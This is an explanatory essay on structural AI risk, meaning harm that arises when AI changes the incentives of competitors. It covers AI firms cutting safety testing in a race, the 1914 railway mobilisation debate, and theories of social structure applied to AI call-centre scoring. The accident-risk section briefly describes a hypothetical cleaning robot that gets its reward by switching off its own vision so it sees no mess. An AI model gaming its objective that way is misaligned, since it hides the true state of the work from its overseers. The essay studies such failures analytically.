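# Structural AI risk: how AI can cause harm by changing incentives, with no culprit and no malfunction

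## What gap was the idea of structural AI risk meant to fill?

Structural AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm by changing the conditions under which people, firms and states make decisions, even when nobody means harm and every system works as designed. The term goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay that the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. At the time, most people who worked on the dangers of AI sorted them into two groups, misuse of an AI system and failure of the system itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division useful but too narrow, because a technology can do great damage even when nobody misuses it and it works properly. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later explanation of the idea, Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of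 fossil fuels, which change the climate even though engines and power stations work as designed.

### Misuse and accidents in 2019

Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly those with malicious intent. A typical example in 2019 was the deepfake, a synthetic photograph, video or recording that could pass for a real one. A forger could use it to stir up political trouble or to run phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away passwords. A year before the essay came out, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed such dangers in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, new ones possible and attackers harder to trace. People who worried about misuse therefore discussed whether to review AI research before publication, to keep dangerous capabilities from those who would misuse them.

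Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in ways their makers or users did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traced such accidents to different stages of building a system, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer may give the robot the wrong goal, so that it knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. The designer may know the right goal but be unable to check the robot's work often enough. Or the goal may be right, but the robot might cause harm while learning, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket. These are all engineering problems, and researchers in this tradition worked on making systems easier to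 understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Both groups knew they were leaving something out. Amodei and colleagues said they supported work on economics and policy, but confined themselves to accidents. Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect threats such as mass unemployment, and also threats that arise when actors without any malice interact. For example, competing groups might neglect safety to get ahead of one another, or conflicts might escalate uncontrollably because weapons act ever faster. Brundage and colleagues called these threats "real, important, and urgent" and left them for further study. Dafoe, one of the 26 authors, took up the subject a year later in the Lawfare essay he co-wrote.

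### From the last link in the chain to the slope

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who investigate a harm as misuse or as an accident tend to stop at the last link in the causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policymakers then concentrate on that link too, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. But the chain often runs much further back, and a government or a company could have stepped in at each earlier link.

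Stopping at the last link in the causal chain also determines who has to change. An analyst of misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or keep the tool out of their reach. An analyst of accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, one agent could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. We can call this the agent-centred view. It includes accidents, even though in ordinary speech an accident is often nobody's fault. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about existential risk, observed that the word does tend to carry blame when a company has released a product. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

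Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument depends mostly on the premise that, in many situations, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Asking whether this is true of a particular case may be called the single-actor test. For a lone forger with a deepfake, the answer is no, because without the forger there would be no forgery. If a hundred other people are ready to make the same video, the answer is yes, and it makes sense to ask why so many of them find it worthwhile. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the premise as a starting assumption and do not try to measure how often it holds, so anyone who applies the idea has to check it case by case.

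They use the example of an avalanche, and suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone explain that many people could set off the avalanche, so preventing it by working on individuals would mean stopping every one of them. Suppose that twenty hikers cross a slope and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a slide. The chance of at least one slide is then about 64 per cent. Keeping one hiker at home lowers it only to about 62 per cent. Moving the trail to gentler ground, where each hiker's chance is 2.5 per cent, lowers it to about 40 per cent with all twenty still walking. Unlike the hikers, who have no effect on how steep the slope is, firms and states help create the pressures under which they act.

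In the essay, the steepness of the slope stands for the environment in which people act and the incentives they face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest several things to look for in a new technology. It might make defensive moves hard to tell from aggressive ones, spread easily to people who will use it harmfully, or leave rivals less certain of each other's position. It might also create a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, or make a competition look as if the winner will take everything. Any of these can give even well-meaning and competent people a reason to take risks.

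### Two directions of influence

AI can change structure by altering what rivals are able to do to each other or what is profitable for a firm, which can push sensible decision-makers towards harmful or risky choices. The resulting harm need not involve an AI system at all. Existing structure can also change how people build and use AI, when worries about a career, a market or a military rival lead them to accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. In that case, an AI system may well cause the harm directly, and the event can look at first like an ordinary accident or misuse.

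Two of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples were specific past cases, the European railway timetables of 1914 and Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. Three more concerned security. AI might help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces, cyber attackers might gain more from AI than defenders do, and armed forces might feel pressure to adopt autonomous weapons if their adversaries do. The rest were monopoly, the replacement of workers by machines, and the erosion of privacy. Several of the examples were conjectures about the future. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of the nuclear case remained to be seen, and they granted that malice could also cause a crisis to escalate or privacy to erode.

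Because the cases overlap in this way, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective to complement the other two. An investigator can ask both why the software failed in a crash and why its makers were in such a hurry. They wanted the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy to be joined by social scientists and historians, who have long studied how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone necessarily intending them. They also wanted more thought about shared norms and institutions. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once. States have no comparable authority above them, which makes the international problem harder, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and from the Montreal Protocol, the agreement that protects the ozone layer.

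The perspective soon turned into a category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe speak of "structural risks" near the end of the essay. In slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) put "structural sources of risk" alongside accidents and misuse and listed eight of them, including diffuse harms, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as general reasons why AI is hard to govern. One of them is that the subject is highly technical, so the list covers much more than incentives. Five months after the essay, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used "structural risks" for risks that do not quite fit narrow definitions of accident and misuse, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. Three-way and four-way divisions are now common.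 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last being harms for which no single agent is at fault.

### How a bad outcome can arise when nobody wants it

Economists had explained this kind of harm long before anyone applied the explanation to AI, and their terms are used throughout the subject. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with Teddy Green, a professional ice hockey player who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Other players knew about the injury and still went without helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One told *Newsweek* that it was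 foolish not to wear a helmet, and that everybody would wear one without complaint if the league required it.

An incentive is anything that makes one option more attractive than another to the person choosing. The players' wish to win conflicted with their wish to avoid injury. EconPort, a teaching site for economics, turns the story into a game between two teams that care more about winning than about safety. Each team's first choice is to play without helmets while its opponents wear them. Its second choice is for both teams to wear helmets, its third is for neither team to wear them, and its last is to wear helmets while its opponents don't. So each team does better without helmets, whatever the other team decides.

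An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who chose it. A team that takes its helmets off worsens its opponents' chances, and has no reason to count that as a loss. The traditional example is pollution. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluter weighs the direct costs of production against the profit but ignores the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than is best for society. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when one company's research adds to knowledge that others can use. Amodei and colleagues touched on the concept when they wrote that avoiding a robot's side effects is really a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, but they looked for the solution in the robot's design. Someone taking a structural perspective would also ask what the robot's maker gains by leaving that solution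 out.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor can gain by changing only their own choice. Two teams playing without helmets are in equilibrium, because if only one team wore helmets, it would protect its players' heads but give up its chances of winning. An equilibrium can be good or bad for the actors in it. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road are also in equilibrium, and they all benefit from it.

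An outcome is Pareto-inferior when another feasible outcome is better for at least one actor and worse for none. The bareheaded match is Pareto-inferior because, if both sides wore helmets, each team's odds of winning would be the same and fewer players would get hurt. Schelling called such a situation an "inefficient equilibrium", in which everyone is doing the best they can given what the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all chose the opposite.

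Askell and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI companies. Suppose that several firms are developing similar systems, that finishing first pays more than finishing second, and that careful testing takes time and money. A firm that cuts back on testing improves its expected position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut back too. Once all the firms have done so, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their products are riskier. The argument depends on finishing first bringing at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be missing, since a latecomer can borrow from the front-runner's research and may face more settled regulation.

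Whether competition is harmful also depends on whose losses one counts. In a price war, all the firms would be better off if they could agree to stop, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues count this as the same kind of problem among the firms, with mostly good effects for everyone else. A race to neglect safety can hurt both the firms and the public. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

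## Did railway timetables help cause the First World War?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earliest example is the European railway system of 1914. According to the interpretation they cite, the armies' train schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In this view, the schedules helped start and widen the war, although most governments were acting defensively and knew little about one another's plans. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered. That debate shows what someone has to prove before blaming a disaster on structure.

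### Why an army could not afford to be late

The continental powers of 1914 relied on reservists, civilians with military training. To mobilise, a government called them up, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by train. This could multiply the strength of its army in two weeks. One German army corps needed 6,010 railway cars, according to an article by Peter Tsouras for HistoryNet, a popular history site. Since the trains shared the same lines, a change to one part of the mobilisation plan could disrupt the rest.

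*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects warnings from generals who thought even a short delay could be disastrous. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. A Russian general feared losing the war before Russia had time to start fighting.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such fears can push a peaceful government into war. Suppose that mobilising always leads to war, and that a government loses 50 units in a war it is ready for, 100 in a war where its enemy has a head start, and nothing if peace holds. If the chance that the enemy is about to mobilise is p, the government's expected loss is 100p if it waits and 50 if it mobilises, so it does better to mobilise once p is above 50 per cent. If it lost only 60 units when the enemy had a head start,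 it would do better to wait until p was above 83 per cent. Two governments in this position can both prefer peace and still end up at war, because each one's precautions raise the other's estimate of p.

Germany had a special reason to hurry. It expected to fight France and Russia together, and it could mobilise faster than Russia. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would send seven of its eight armies against France, mostly through Belgium, and turn on Russia after winning in the west. The plan could succeed only while Russia was still assembling its troops. It also depended on capturing the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare its defence or blow up the bridges and tunnels. German units would therefore attack as soon as mobilisation began. Other countries could in principle mobilise and then wait behind their borders, but for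 Germany mobilisation meant war. The German General Staff kept the Liège attack secret even from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

### From Russia's first preparations to the Kaiser's change of mind

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia supported Serbia. On 24 and 25 July Russian ministers agreed on secret preparations to speed up any later mobilisation, and the first reports of these reached Berlin on 26 July.

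Russia's leaders then decided to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, and announced that they would do so on 29 July. Their generals objected that no plan for a partial mobilisation existed. Improvising one would throw the railway timetables into confusion and make it harder to mobilise against Germany afterwards. Faced with a choice between full mobilisation and backing down, the government ordered full mobilisation on the evening of 30 July. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep the order secret for a while, but the next morning the German ambassador came to the ministry with one of the red posters announcing it.

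Berlin had reliable confirmation shortly before noon on 31 July and ordered its own preliminary measures about an hour later. It also sent Russia an ultimatum that expired at noon on 1 August. According to the chronology *On This Day*, France ordered mobilisation at 3.40 that afternoon and Germany at 5, and Germany declared war on Russia at 7.10, using a text drafted before noon.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, set out most of this sequence in advance in a memorandum to Bethmann on 29 July (German History in Documents and Images, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, he wrote, it would have to mobilise the rest of its army as protection against Russia. That would make a clash with Russia inevitable and oblige Germany, as an ally, to mobilise too. Russia would call up the rest of its forces and say that Germany was attacking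 it, and France would have to join in under its treaty with Russia. The result would be "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe". Moltke was not neutral, since he accused Russia of cleverly arranging the whole affair and wanted his government to act before Germany's position got worse. Still, the memorandum shows that he understood where mobilisation would lead.

The best-known story about the timetables dates from the afternoon of 1 August, when the German ambassador in London mistakenly reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. Kaiser Wilhelm II was delighted and told Moltke to march the whole army east, against Russia alone. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the Kaiser would get a disorganised mob without supplies. Wilhelm still held the troops back from Luxembourg until a telegram from King George V cleared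 up the misunderstanding. He then told Moltke to do what he wanted, as Historydraft's *Wrong Information* relates.

Moltke may have been wrong about the trains. Hermann von Staab, who had run the General Staff's railway department, was outraged when he learned of the conversation after the war. In 1925 he published a book to show that he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days. Staab was defending his department's reputation, and nobody could test his schedule. Even if Staab was right, the Kaiser had asked for a war against Russia alone, so more flexible timetables might have made the war smaller without preventing it.

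### The case for war by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the theory its name in *War by Timetable* (1969). He claimed that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen (quoted by Derrick in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK's National Archives). Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) tells a similar story, in which heads of government try to avoid war but military schedules force them into it.

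Van Evera gives a more careful explanation, in which the main cause is what he calls the cult of the offensive. Before 1914, soldiers and politicians across Europe believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. They were wrong, because machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all made defence easier. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, tried to prove mathematically that better guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute each, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch's calculation does not account for the possibility that the defenders are in a trench while the attackers are crossing open ground.

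The theory needs this belief as well as the railways, because the same trains would have given better-informed governments less reason to hurry. A few days' head start matters a great deal if the side that has it can overrun its neighbour, and much less if the neighbour can hold its line with fewer men. In the calculation above, the belief raises the loss from a late start from 60 units to 100. Van Evera thinks that generals who understood the strength of the defence would have drawn up more flexible plans, and that politicians could have waited.

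Van Evera also looked for signs that governments were trying to move first. He examined five important military steps, the German attack on Liège and four French or Russian mobilisation measures, and found that governments had tried to hide four of the five. Rivals noticed most of the secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so mobilising first could gain a country only about two to four days at most. Van Evera admits that direct evidence of motives is scarce, and he concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure". He also considers the role of Russia's inflexible plans "overblown", because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew about the full one.

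Railways also influenced Germany in a way unrelated to timetables. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years and was building strategic lines in Poland. Bethmann said in July 1914 that Germany's position would be untenable once these were finished. A government that believes this has a reason to fight early even if its enemy poses no immediate threat. Political scientists call such a war preventive, and use "pre-emptive" for a war that a state starts because it fears its enemy is about to attack. It is much harder to say that nobody chose to fight in a preventive war than in a pre-emptive one.

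### Did anyone choose the war?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that politicians lost control to their generals. He returned to the question in a published debate, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, where he says the idea has always been attractive because it clears the politicians of blame. He thinks Russia's leaders knew that their early preparations might provoke Germany, since otherwise they would have had no need to hide them. Everyone also understood that matters could escalate very quickly once Germany responded.

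Trachtenberg accepts the timetable theory's claim that Russia's full mobilisation cut off negotiations that might have succeeded, calling it "largely correct". But those negotiations had become serious only because war was so close. Until 29 July the German government thought that Russia was bluffing. After learning of Russia's partial mobilisation, Bethmann demanded at 3 a.m. on the 30th that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Preparing for war could therefore press the other side to negotiate, but it could also end the negotiations. Governments that took this risk did so knowingly, rather than being carried into war by railway timetables.

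The German historian Fritz Fischer went much further in two books published in 1961 and 1969, arguing that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. In his account, its leaders wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, and in late July they waited for Russia to mobilise first so that they could present their own war as defensive. If this is right, Russia's mobilisation gave Germany a pretext, and the railway timetables explain little about why the war began. The war then had a culpable actor, meaning someone who can fairly be blamed for a harm because of intent, recklessness or negligence.

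Some of the evidence fits Fischer's account. *The First World War*, a history of the last years of the Habsburg Monarchy, records that Moltke drafted the demand for passage through Belgium on 26 July, four days before Russia's full mobilisation. But a general staff prepares for wars that its government may not want, so the draft does not prove that anyone had decided to fight. Other evidence is weaker than Fischer made it look. He cited a memorandum for his claim that in December 1912 Bethmann saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. Trachtenberg checked the memorandum and found that Bethmann had insisted on keeping the military's preparations secret from the public and on having no press campaign.

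Trachtenberg also found French leaders who sounded much like the German ones. General de Castelnau, one of France's most senior officers, wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Poincaré worried that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker reject the comparison. Schuker replies that in France and Russia such thinking was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. Copeland argues that France and Russia mobilised because they believed, correctly, that Germany was determined to go to war, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia.

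In the earlier calculation, a government that expects to lose 50 units from war will wait as long as p is low enough, but one that thinks it will be better off fighting now than keeping the peace will mobilise whatever p is. Both send the same trains along the same lines, and both will probably claim to be defending themselves, so Copeland regards the order in which Germany and Russia mobilised as a distraction from the question of what each government wanted.

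Historians have not settled that question. In 2007 one of Fischer's supporters still described a near-consensus that German and Austrian policy had caused the war. By 2014 a reviewer of six new books thought Fischer's thesis "almost dead". Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 debate, expected the disagreement to last for ever.

### What would have happened without the timetables?

Nobody claims that the railways malfunctioned, but the people who used them may still be culpable. Working railways can carry an aggressor's army as well as a defender's, and a leader can be culpable without wanting a world war. In *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), the historian Konrad Jarausch describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk. Bethmann later said that all nations were guilty but that Germany bore "a large part of the blame", and he admitted that the war had been a preventive one "in a certain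 sense". Jervis thinks that German fears of Russia were reasonable, but a leader with reasonable fears may still be reckless if he knowingly risks a great war.

Whether the timetables mattered depends on what the same governments would have done without them. Van Evera's evidence suggests that Germany would have attacked even if Russia had had a workable plan for partial mobilisation. He thinks the fighting might well have stayed in eastern Europe if Germany had planned for a limited war there. The timetables therefore seem more likely to have widened the war than to have started it. But the war could have widened without them, because France might have attacked while most of the German army was in Poland, as German planners assumed it would.

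The case also does badly on the single-actor test. If Copeland is right, a German government with other aims could have prevented the war. Trachtenberg spreads the responsibility more widely, but he too thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently if Russia had prepared more slowly, Britain had pressed for a settlement sooner, or Germany had taken an interest in one before the last moment. The pressure to mobilise made each of these choices harder. Calling the war a harm without a culprit would require showing that governments that wanted peace could not have resisted this pressure, and for Germany, at least, that remains in dispute.

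## What does "structure" mean, and where was the word borrowed from?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain structure only briefly, as the environment and incentives in a situation. They add that social scientists often contrast the word with agency, people's capacity to choose and act. The railway timetables of 1914 count as structure in this sense, but not in some of the theories that made the word familiar, because political scientists, economists and sociologists have each given it their own meanings.

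Sewell (1992), in *A Theory of Structure*, admitted that social scientists find it hard to define "structure" without using the word itself, and warned that it makes whatever it describes sound important and fixed, like the girders of a building. Sociologists usually mean something hard and material by it, as opposed to culture, while many anthropologists mean culture itself. In 1989, Douglas Porpora counted four common meanings within sociology alone, which are listed in Carrigan (2014), *Four concepts of social structure*: stable patterns in how large numbers of people behave, lawlike regularities among social facts, relationships between social positions, and shared rules and resources. Porpora (2016), in *Whatever happened to social structure?*, later compared his discipline to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose.

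Suppose supervisors at a call centre have time to listen to two calls in every hundred. The company then buys AI software that cheaply transcribes and scores every call, and its competitors can buy the same software. The software works as designed and the managers mean no harm, but the staff lose the small freedoms that made the job bearable, such as a pause after an abusive caller. Whether AI has changed the structure here depends on which theory of structure one uses.

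### Are weapons part of the structure of world politics?

In international relations, the strictest definition of structure comes from Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, a theory that explains states' behaviour mainly by their position in the international system. For Waltz, structure consists of anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states, and the distribution of capabilities among them, above all the number of great powers. He attributes everything else to the "units", his word for states.

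Waltz treated changes in technology as changes in the units, which can matter enormously without being structural. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) wrote that big changes in transport, communication and warfare strongly affect how states interact, but happen at the unit level. He thought nuclear weapons were the greatest such change in modern history, and perhaps in all history. They decisively changed how some states protect themselves, but each state still had to look after its own security, so the structure remained anarchic.

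By this standard, two of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples are not about structure. Railways are a means of transport, and AI that helped one state find another's missile submarines would be a change in warfare, which Waltz would presumably have classed with nuclear weapons. AI could still change structure in his sense indirectly, by creating a new great power or leaving only one. Waltz expected a change in the number of great powers to matter, because states are less certain of one another's strength, and of how well alliances will hold, when there are many great powers than when there are two.

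Waltz modelled his theory partly on the way economists describe markets, so it applies easily to the call centre. The structure would consist of the number and size of the competing firms and the fact that no one directs them. If all the firms bought the software, each would change how it manages its staff, but the structure would stay the same. It would change only if the software helped a few large firms drive out the rest.

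Glenn Snyder wanted neorealism to explain more without becoming much more complicated. His article *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory* (1996), quoted at length in a 2008 summary on the blog To Prove Nothing, introduced a category of "structural modifiers" that includes institutions, norms, military technology such as nuclear weapons, and the ability of states to communicate and cooperate. Snyder kept these separate from the features of individual states, where Waltz had placed weapons, and from the dealings between states, which Snyder called "process". In the call centre example, the software would be a modifier because it leaves the number of competitors unchanged but makes competition push each of them towards closer supervision.

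Military technology also enters the theory through the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the hypotheses about this balance as a variation of neorealism. Van Evera's explanation of 1914 belongs to this line of work, as does the worry that AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders. But Van Evera blamed a mistaken belief about the balance, and such a belief has no obvious place in a theory that counts only material capabilities.

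Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, made beliefs part of the definition of structure. Constructivists hold that relations between states depend on shared ideas as well as material power. *Constructing International Politics* (Wendt, 1995), a reply to the neorealist John Mearsheimer, describes social structures as having three elements, shared knowledge, material resources and practices. Wendt's best-known illustration is that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Americans regard Britain as a friend and North Korea as an enemy.

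Wendt applied the same reasoning to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. He considered this a structure of shared distrust, in which states assume the worst about each other. States sustain the distrust by arming themselves and can reduce it by reassuring their rivals, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s. The Cold War ended when the great powers stopped acting on the shared understandings that had sustained it.

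Waltz argued against this kind of optimism, although he was writing about people who expected democracy to bring peace. Without an authority above them, he argued, states cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy. Wendt had already answered a similar point from Mearsheimer by writing that he could not be certain of walking safely to class either, but that a danger can be possible without being likely. They disagree about whether uncertainty about others is enough to make states prepare for the worst, or does so only when states already distrust one another.

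If Wendt is right, the effect of a military AI system depends on who has it and what others believe about them. A widespread belief that states are in an AI race could also be part of the structure, and could help cause such a race. In the call centre, staff may see a recorded call as an offer of help or as evidence for a dismissal, depending on whether they trust their managers. Wendt thinks that structure shapes not only actors' incentives but also what they want and who they take themselves to be. After some years of scores, a supervisor might come to think that good work means a high score. An analyst who looked only at incentives would treat the supervisor's aims as given and miss that change.

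### Rules of the game, or an equilibrium?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's mention of incentives points to economics, particularly to Douglass North. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance Through Time*, North (1994) wrote that "institutions form the incentive structure of a society". He defined institutions as constraints that people devise to govern their dealings with each other. They include formal rules such as laws, informal ones such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. Organisations such as banks or universities are not institutions in this sense, but players in a game whose rules are the institutions. North observed that where the rules reward piracy, people will form pirate organisations and invest in becoming better pirates.

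North treated technology and institutions as separate factors that together determine what it costs to produce and exchange things. AI can therefore change what people gain from a choice without any change in the rules. *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (North, 1992) explains how this works in employment. Employers pay for both the quantity and the quality of work, and both are expensive to measure. Employees who feel cheated can therefore slack off unnoticed, so it matters whether they think their terms are fair. North argued that if employers could measure and enforce performance cheaply, what employees thought of the rules would matter very little.

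The call centre's managers used to have a practical reason to keep the staff's goodwill. The software weakens that reason, even though the employment contract, the labour law and the managers' intentions have not changed. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. How much the reason weakens depends on what the software can measure. If it scores the length and tone of a call but cannot detect whether the caller's problem was solved, the company still relies on goodwill for the part of the work that matters most to customers.

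Technology and rules are hard to separate completely. North counted enforcement as part of an institution, and software that catches every breach of a rule changes how the company enforces it. He also thought changes in relative prices had been the most common outside cause of institutional change. When something becomes cheaper, some people see a chance to do better under different rules, so they renegotiate contracts or lobby for new laws. The call centre firms might press for the right to record staff without consent, while unions press for limits. North expected such change to be mostly gradual. He also expected formal rules to serve those with the bargaining power to make them, so some people may have shaped a structure even when nobody seems to have caused a particular harm.

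Other scholars think North did not explain why anyone obeys the rules. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, contrasts North's approach with that of Andrew Schotter, Randall Calvert and Avner Greif, for whom an institution is itself an equilibrium, or in Calvert's words, "an equilibrium of behavior in an underlying game". Nearly everyone must find it worthwhile to follow the institution's rules nearly all the time, given that nearly everyone else does.

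Shepsle illustrates the difference with the United States Senate. Under its standing rules, ending debate on a change to those rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting, and the rules carry over from one Congress to the next. But the majority leader could declare on the opening day that the Senate is a new body and has no rules yet. If the presiding officer and a simple majority agreed, the two-thirds requirement would be gone. The requirement protects the minority only as long as most senators prefer to respect it. In North's view, at least as Shepsle presents it, players choose among the moves the rules allow, so the leader would never consider such a declaration.

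Calvert similarly described the underlying game as only the physical facts of a situation. Everything people have built on those facts, including the rules, then has to appear as behaviour and expectations. A technology that changes the physical facts can therefore undermine an institution directly, before anyone changes a rule. The call centre's handbook may always have forbidden unscheduled breaks, but the institution that governed the work was an understanding that supervisors would overlook short breaks and staff would make an effort when nobody was listening. The software can end that understanding even if the handbook stays the same.

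Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain why such an arrangement can survive many changes and then give way. An equilibrium usually holds for a range of values of the surrounding conditions, which they call parameters. Suppose the company loses £25 of work per person per week by leaving staff unchecked, but checking their calls would cost £40, so it leaves them alone. If AI software cuts the cost of checking to £30, the company still leaves them alone. If a better version cuts it to £20, the company starts checking everyone. Someone who studied only the first version would conclude that AI had no effect on how the company treated its staff.

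Greif and Laitin also describe quasi-parameters, which are conditions that an institution slowly changes by operating. In the call centre, goodwill could be one. Suppose that after a few years of constant checking, staff do only what the software scores, so that leaving them unchecked would now cost £50 a week. The company would then keep checking even if the software's price rose back to £40. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the new arrangement has reinforced itself. An arrangement can also undermine itself. If staff who were never checked had gradually become lazier, until the loss exceeded £40, the company would have started checking them even without AI. Before blaming the software, an investigator would need to know whether the old understanding was already failing.

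### Structure that people remake by using it

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens called structure "dual", because it shapes what people do and exists only because they keep doing it. He rejected the idea that structure stands outside people and constrains them. Sewell explains this with Giddens's own comparison to language. Speakers need grammar to form a sentence, and they keep the grammar in use by speaking. Structure, like grammar, makes action possible as well as limiting it. Because people know a good deal about what they are doing, they can use their knowledge in new ways. If enough people do so, or a few who are powerful enough, they may transform the structure.

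Giddens formally defines structure as rules and resources, which exist only as traces in people's memories and in what people do. Sewell liked the idea of duality but found this definition vague, and said Giddens gave no examples of the rules behind any actual practice. The definition is also hard to apply to technology, since a server full of recorded calls is not a memory trace. The usual solution is to look at how people use the technology. According to Talking About Organizations' *Structuration Theory*, Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole distinguished the rules and resources a technology offers, the general intent behind its features, and the way its users adapt it in practice.

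The makers of the call-scoring software might have intended it for training. A manager who needs to justify a pay decision then finds the scores convenient, and the staff learn to use the phrases that raise them. Each pay round based on scores makes it more normal to manage people this way. Nobody decided on this arrangement, and the software did not impose it, since managers at another company might look at the scores once and forget about them. Giddens's view implies that we cannot infer an AI system's effect on society from its design.

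Margaret Archer, another British sociologist, objected that Giddens tied structure and action too closely together. According to a University of Missouri–St. Louis page on her criticism, she argued that social scientists should treat the two as independent so that they can study how each affects the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name neither Giddens nor Archer, but their approach is closer to Archer's because they ask separately how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI.

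### The meaning that the 2019 essay needs

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cannot use Waltz's definition, because their argument requires that a new technology can change structure without changing the number of great powers. North's concept of institutions is also too narrow, because it covers rules, and a submarine-hunting AI system is not a rule. The definition must also include beliefs, because a competition that people wrongly think is winner-take-all can push them into taking risks as effectively as one that is. The best fit combines Snyder's modifiers, North's incentive structure (including technology, which North kept separate from institutions), and the part of Wendt's account that covers what actors believe about each other. The phrase "environment and incentives" is loose enough to cover roughly this combination, so its looseness is useful.

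Defining structure as the environment in which people make decisions also has a drawback, because it excludes much less than Waltz's definition does. Under Waltz's definition, anyone can count the great powers before a crisis and say whether the structure has changed. But almost any circumstance that influences a decision is part of somebody's environment, so an analyst who knows that a disaster has happened can always find a structural cause. Sewell's warning about the word applies here, because calling a cause structural makes it sound deep and hard to change, whether or not anyone has shown that it is.

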